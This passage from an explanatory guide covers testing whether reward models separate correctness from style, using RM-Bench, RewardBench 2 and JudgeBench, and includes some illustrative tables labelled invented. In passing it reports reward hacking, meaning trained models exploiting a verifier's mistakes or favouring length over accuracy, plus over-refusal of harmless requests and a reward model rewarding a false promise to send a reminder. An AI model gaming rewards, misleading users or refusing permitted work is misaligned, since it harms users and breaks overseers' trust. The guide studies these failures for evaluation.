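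On MultiPref, the new model had an AUROC of 0.615, compared with 0.458 for a Bradley–Terry model trained on majority votes, and was just as accurate at predicting the preferred response. On HelpSteer2, a model that predicted how many annotators would give each rating from 1 to 5 had the best AUROC, 0.648. This was about 0.16 above the best Bradley–Terry model, but its accuracy at predicting preferences was lower, at 65.9% instead of 68.3%.

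An AUROC of 0.615 means that when the model compares an agreed pair with a disputed one, it ranks the agreed pair as more disputed nearly four times out of ten. The model is too unreliable for decisions about individual pairs, but it can help a team choose which pairs to send to more annotators. The spread does not show why a pair is disputed, so a verifier or an expert should check correctness first.

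### Keeping the style that people value

Training a model only on correctness doesn't teach it to write in the style that most people prefer. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* describes one solution: train with a verifier first, then use demonstrations or preferences to improve the model's language. The final stage should keep a correctness check, because without one it could bring back the trade-off between length and accuracy.

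Another solution is to keep the style score and let it vary with the user or the task. The reward model in *RLBFF* accepts any principle at the time of use, so a developer could ask for brevity in a trivia app and detailed explanations in a tutoring app, while scoring accuracy the same way in both. A developer using ODIN could similarly keep part of the length score among answers that pass a check, instead of discarding it all.

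Even when correctness and style are scored separately, training can penalise an acceptable answer more than the developer intended. GRPO compares each answer's score with the average for its group, so when every answer is correct, the plainest one still falls below average. The original version of GRPO also divides each difference from the average by the standard deviation of the group's scores. For two correct answers scoring 0.95 and 1.05, this turns differences of −0.05 and +0.05 into −1 and +1. A wrong answer scoring 0 and a right one scoring 1 would get the same values.

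A narrow band for style therefore does not protect a plain correct answer when the whole group is correct. A developer can skip the division, which keeps the differences at 0.05. If annotators are likely to disagree about the style, giving both answers the same score removes the push toward either style.

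## Testing whether correctness and style have been separated

Style can still affect a reward model's correctness score even when the model has a separate output for style. In *RM-Bench*, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) examined an NVIDIA reward model that scores correctness and verbosity separately. It gave right answers clearly higher correctness scores than wrong ones only on safety questions, and the two sets of scores overlapped heavily in mathematics and code. A developer therefore has to test the scores and then test the language model trained on them.

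### Four versions of each answer

The basic test uses a right and a wrong answer to each question, each written in a plain and a polished version. For the boiling-water question, the plain versions are "212 °F" and "180 °F", and the polished versions put the same figures in a clear explanation.

1. Choose questions with checkable answers, and keep them out of the training data.
2. Sample answers from one model until a verifier has passed one and failed another, so that the errors are ones models really make.
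3. Write a plain and a polished version of each answer without changing its main claims.
4. Check all four versions again, because shortening a wrong answer can remove the sentence with the error.
5. Score the four versions and count how often each right one outscores each wrong one.

The decisive comparison is between the plain right answer and the polished wrong one, because a taste for polish then favours the error. The table gives invented results for three reward models on 200 questions:

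| Right answer | Wrong answer | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polished | Plain | 99% | 80% | 54% |
| Plain | Plain | 92% | 80% | 82% |
| Polished | Polished | 91% | 78% | 80% |
| Plain | Polished | 42% | 78% | 96% |
| Average | | 81% | 79% | 78% |

Model A has the best average, but it ranks the polished wrong answer above the plain right one on 58% of questions. The margin of error is about 7 points, so chance is unlikely to explain why this figure is above 50%. Model B misses about a fifth of the errors regardless of style, so its error recognition needs to improve. Model C passes the decisive test because it is biased towards plain answers, and it does little better than guessing when the right answer is the polished one.

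Subtracting the fourth row from the first gives a rough measure of style bias: 57 points for A, 2 for B and −42 for C. Among the same four versions, the two right answers should have nearly equal correctness scores, while a separate style score should be higher for whichever one users prefer.

"Polished" can mean longer, better formatted or more confident. If a model fails, the developer can repeat the test with one of these features at a time.

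### RM-Bench

RM-Bench applies this idea to 1,327 questions in chat, safety, mathematics and code. For chat, Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o write correct answers, then used a special prompt to make it insert factual errors. People checked both versions. For mathematics and code, they sampled several answers from GPT-4o and used automatic checks to select one correct and one incorrect answer.

The right and wrong answers each come in three styles: short, detailed plain text, and detailed text with Markdown formatting such as headings and lists. This gives nine pairings. "Normal" accuracy covers the three pairings with matching styles, "easy" covers the three in which the right answer is more elaborate, and "hard" covers the three in which the wrong answer is more elaborate.

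One example concerns Schrödinger's cat, a thought experiment about quantum superposition. A reward model gave the correct answer a score of 4.48. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement" made the answer wrong but lowered the score only to 4.47. A longer version with the same error scored 4.66.

The 2024 results are dated, but they show how an average can mislead. The best of nearly 40 reward models averaged 70.1%, with 89.0% on easy pairings, 74.7% on normal ones and 46.6% on hard ones. On hard pairings, its accuracy was only 28.4% in mathematics and 30.7% in code. Another model, SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct, had the opposite pattern, with 57.5% on easy pairings and 69.4% on hard ones, much like Model C.

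The safety questions also test for excessive caution. In 157 of them, the request is harmless but sounds alarming, and the wrong answer is a refusal. In the other 284, the request is harmful and the right answer is a refusal. A reward model that always preferred refusals would be right on 64% of the 441 questions, so a developer should report the two groups separately.

*JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested the hardest pairing by asking 21 language models to choose between a short correct answer and a detailed, formatted wrong one. On average, the models chose correctly 65% of the time, ranging from 29.7% for Mistral-Small-24B to 83.6% for Kimi K3 and Muse Glimmer. All the models were openly available, so the results may not hold for the strongest proprietary ones.

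The same study shows how a model can pass this test for the wrong reason. Cao and colleagues had each model compare the answers on 87 qualities, such as conciseness and factual accuracy, then fitted weights to these judgments to predict the benchmark's labels. Average accuracy on new pairs rose from 65% to 94%. But the right answer was always the plain one, and the longer answer was labeled better in only 3.8% of pairs, so the weights could simply have rewarded brevity. Cao and colleagues consider this a plausible explanation and say that the other pairings need separate tests.

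### Several acceptable answers

A reward model can tell right from wrong and still have an arbitrary favourite among the right answers. To test for this, a developer can take questions with several acceptable answers and compare two quantities:

$$\text{spread} = \text{highest acceptable score} - \text{lowest acceptable score}$$

$$\text{margin} = \text{lowest acceptable score} - \text{highest wrong score}$$

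The margin should be positive and larger than the spread. Suppose the request is to name a colour of the rainbow, and the correctness scores are 3.0 for red, 2.8 for green, 2.1 for indigo and 1.9 for brown, which is wrong. Every right answer outscores the wrong one, but the spread among the right answers is 0.9 and the margin between indigo and brown is only 0.2. Indigo is 0.35 below the group's average and brown is 0.55 below, so training with GRPO would make both less likely.

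*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) includes a test of this kind, called Ties, with 102 questions. A reward model's result depends on whether it scores every correct answer above every incorrect one, and on whether the gap between correct and incorrect answers exceeds the gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring correct answers. The other five parts of the 1,865-question benchmark cover factuality, precise instructions, mathematics, safety and staying on topic. In these, the reward model has to pick the one right answer from four, so guessing scores 25%.

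A model that does well on other categories may not do well on Ties. In the 2025 results, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B scored 96.4% on staying on topic but 72.9% on Ties. LMUnit-llama3.1-70b had the highest Ties score among the leading models, 90.6%, but its overall score was 80.5%, compared with 84.1% for the top model.

Training data can make a large difference to Ties scores. Malik and colleagues trained reward models based on Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct on two preference datasets. The best model scored 62.4% with one dataset, 56.0% with the other and 87.6% with both.

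A developer should also include acceptable answers that differ in length, layout and approach, such as two working algorithms for the same task. A reward model may score "red" and "green" equally and still penalise a correct program for using an unusual method.

### JudgeBench and recent scores

*JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) tests whether a judge can recognise subtle errors. The researchers had GPT-4o answer difficult questions several times and kept the questions that received both right and wrong answers. This produced 350 pairs of right and wrong answers in knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. They also removed answers that an automatic checker had marked wrong only because of their format, since a judge could otherwise use the format as a clue.

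The two answers in a JudgeBench pair tend to be similar in style because the same model wrote both. JudgeBench therefore resembles the two middle rows of the four-version table. It measures correctness but is a weak test of whether style can outweigh it. Mistral-Small-24B chose the right answer in 61.7% of the JudgeBench pairs used by Cao and colleagues, compared with 29.7% in the hardest RM-Bench pairing.

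Tan and colleagues give language-model judges each comparison twice, with the answers in opposite orders, and count contradictory choices as wrong. In their 2024 results, GPT-4o scored 56.6% and the best reward model scored 64.3%. OpenAI's o3-mini later reached 80.9%. In a 2026 study by Cao and colleagues, Kimi K3 scored 93.5%, but on a different selection of 154 pairs.

*Skill-RM* (2026) lists recent reward models' results on all three benchmarks. Some come from the models' developers and others from new tests:

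| Reward model | RewardBench 2 | RM-Bench, average | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 84.1% | 92.8% | 80.0% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 78.2% | 82.6% | 73.4% |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-32B | 71.0% | 83.9% | 56.1% |
| Skill-RM with Qwen3.5-27B | 85.0% | 91.5% | 82.1% |

Even 92.8% on RM-Bench does not settle the decisive case. That case is one of nine pairings, so a model that was perfect on the other eight could have this average with only 35% on the decisive one:

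$$9 \times 92.8 - 8 \times 100 = 35.2$$

The true figure is higher if the model made any mistakes on the other eight, but the average alone can't show by how much. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) also averages over the difficulty levels, while *RM-OPD* (2026) calculates easy, normal and hard accuracy separately.

Published scores for RewardBench 2 may leave out the Ties test. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) excludes it because the test does not fit the study's format, and *RM-OPD* uses only the mathematics and safety questions. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RewardBench 2* page lists 188 tested systems and rates the benchmark as not saturated.

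Public benchmarks can also end up in training data. Tan and colleagues suspect this happened with an older benchmark's reasoning questions, on which the best model scored 97%. A developer should therefore keep a private four-version test as well.

### Why agreement with human preferences cannot settle it

Developers often test a reward model on preference pairs held out from training. But the same annotators' tastes shape those labels, so a model that has learned these tastes scores higher for matching them.

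In the earlier dataset of 1,000 pairs, annotators chose the right answer in 90% of the 400 correctness pairs and the longer answer in 70% of the 600 length pairs. On new pairs of the same kind, a reward model that values both correctness and length would agree with annotators 78% of the time:

$$0.4 \times 90\% + 0.6 \times 70\% = 78\%$$

A model that scores only correctness would be at chance on the length pairs, so its agreement would be 66%. The first model would score higher, and the test would not reveal that it prefers long wrong answers to short right ones, because the dataset has no such pairs.

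People sometimes prefer an answer that may be false. In one case from Cao and colleagues, a user asks for a reminder in 30 minutes to pick up milk. One response explains that a language model has no sense of time and offers instructions for setting an alarm. The other promises the reminder. Four of seven people preferred the promise. If the assistant can't send reminders, a reward model that ranks the two responses as the majority did rewards a false promise.

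Human preferences still carry information about correctness. Among 17 reward models that Malik and colleagues trained, agreement with human preferences correlated at 0.94 with the RM-Bench average. But they chose models with a wide range of scores, and a strong model tends to beat a weak one on both tests, so the correlation does not show that a particular model ignores style.

### Testing the trained model

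Good reward-model scores do not guarantee a good language model. Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models to train the same language model with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm. Reward models with RewardBench 2 scores from 49.8% to 68.5% produced similarly good results. Some higher-scoring reward models produced worse results when they were built on a different fine-tuned version of Llama 3.1 from the one being trained.

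The developer should therefore compare the language model before and after training, on the same new requests.

**Correctness at matched length.** Suppose a verifier checks 1,000 answers from each version:

| | Short answers | Share right | Long answers | Share right | All answers right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 700 | 55% | 300 | 75% | 61% |
| After training | 300 | 53% | 700 | 73% | 67% |

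Overall correctness rises by 6 points after training but falls by 2 points within each length group. The model may have learned only to write long answers more often. But extra reasoning can also help it reach the right answer, and the questions in each group may have changed. A fairer test would be to compare both versions on the same questions with the same word limit, and then ask the original model for longer answers. If the original model also reaches 67%, training probably added little besides length.

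The test should use a different verifier from the one used in training, since the model may have learned to exploit the training verifier's mistakes. Language-model judges are a poor substitute for a verifier. When two judges in the study by Cao and colleagues preferred different answers, they agreed on which had the more correct final answer only 66% of the time.

**Growth in length and formatting.** The developer can count words, headings, lists and bold passages in right answers before and after training. If all of these grow while correctness at a fixed length stays the same, the reward probably still favours style. Liu and colleagues compared four language models, each trained with a different reward model. The language models whose reward models had higher hard accuracy in chat lost less of their score when an evaluation controlled for length and formatting. This is weak evidence because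 it comes from only four models.

A test for **needless refusals** needs both harmless requests that sound alarming and requests that the developer's policy says to refuse. A drop in refusals of the harmless requests is an improvement only if the model still refuses the others.

**Loss of valid alternatives.** The developer can ask a question with several good answers 100 times and count how often each appears. Suppose the model first names red 40 times, blue 25, green 20 and violet 15, but after training names red 97 times and blue 3. Its accuracy is 100% both times. One measure of variety uses the share $p_i$ of each answer:

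$$\text{effective number of answers} = \frac{1}{\sum_i p_i^2}$$

This falls from 3.5 to about 1.1. For code or essays, someone first has to group the answers by approach, because differently worded answers may use the same idea.

Each failure suggests where to look for an earlier mistake:

| Result | Likely mistake |
|---|---|
| A polished wrong answer beats a plain right one | The training data lacked such pairs, or the reward let style offset errors |
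| A plain wrong answer beats a polished right one | The developer overcorrected for style, or used corrective pairs in which the plain answer always won |
| Wrong answers win even when the styles match | The correctness labels or the verifier were unreliable, or the reward model was too weak |
| Acceptable answers get very different correctness scores | The developer treated acceptable rejected answers as failures |
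| Answers grow longer but are no more often right at the same length | Style preferences still drive the reward |
| The model refuses harmless requests | The data had too few pairs in which a needless refusal lost |
| Valid alternatives disappear | Training pushed down acceptable rejected answers, or magnified small differences in style |
| The reward model passes but the trained model fails | The problem lies in how training used the scores, or the test answers differed from the trained model's own |

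These are starting points, since a failure can have several causes. In the last case, the developer can score the trained model's answers with the reward model and look for wrong answers with high scores.

### When the answers are right but people like them less

A developer who treats every style preference as bias may cause the opposite failure, a model whose answers are as accurate as before but harder to read, too brief or unpleasant in tone. None of the correctness checks will detect this.

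Human preferences are the right test here, provided that both answers are correct. The developer can collect questions that the old and new models both answer correctly, hide which model wrote which answer, and ask users to choose one or call a tie. Suppose users prefer the old answer in 110 of 200 pairs and the new one in 60, with 30 ties. They then prefer the old answer in 65% of the decided pairs, with a 95% interval of about 57% to 72%, so the new model's answers have probably lost something users valued.

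Asking users about specific qualities helps identify which ones they miss. Cao and colleagues had seven people compare two answers about which kind of stand mixer to buy. All seven found one answer more concise and the other more vivid, but their overall choices split three to three, with one abstention. If most users miss the same quality, the developer can restore it through a style score that applies only to correct answers. If users are divided, as they were here, the developer can let each user choose between short and vivid answers.
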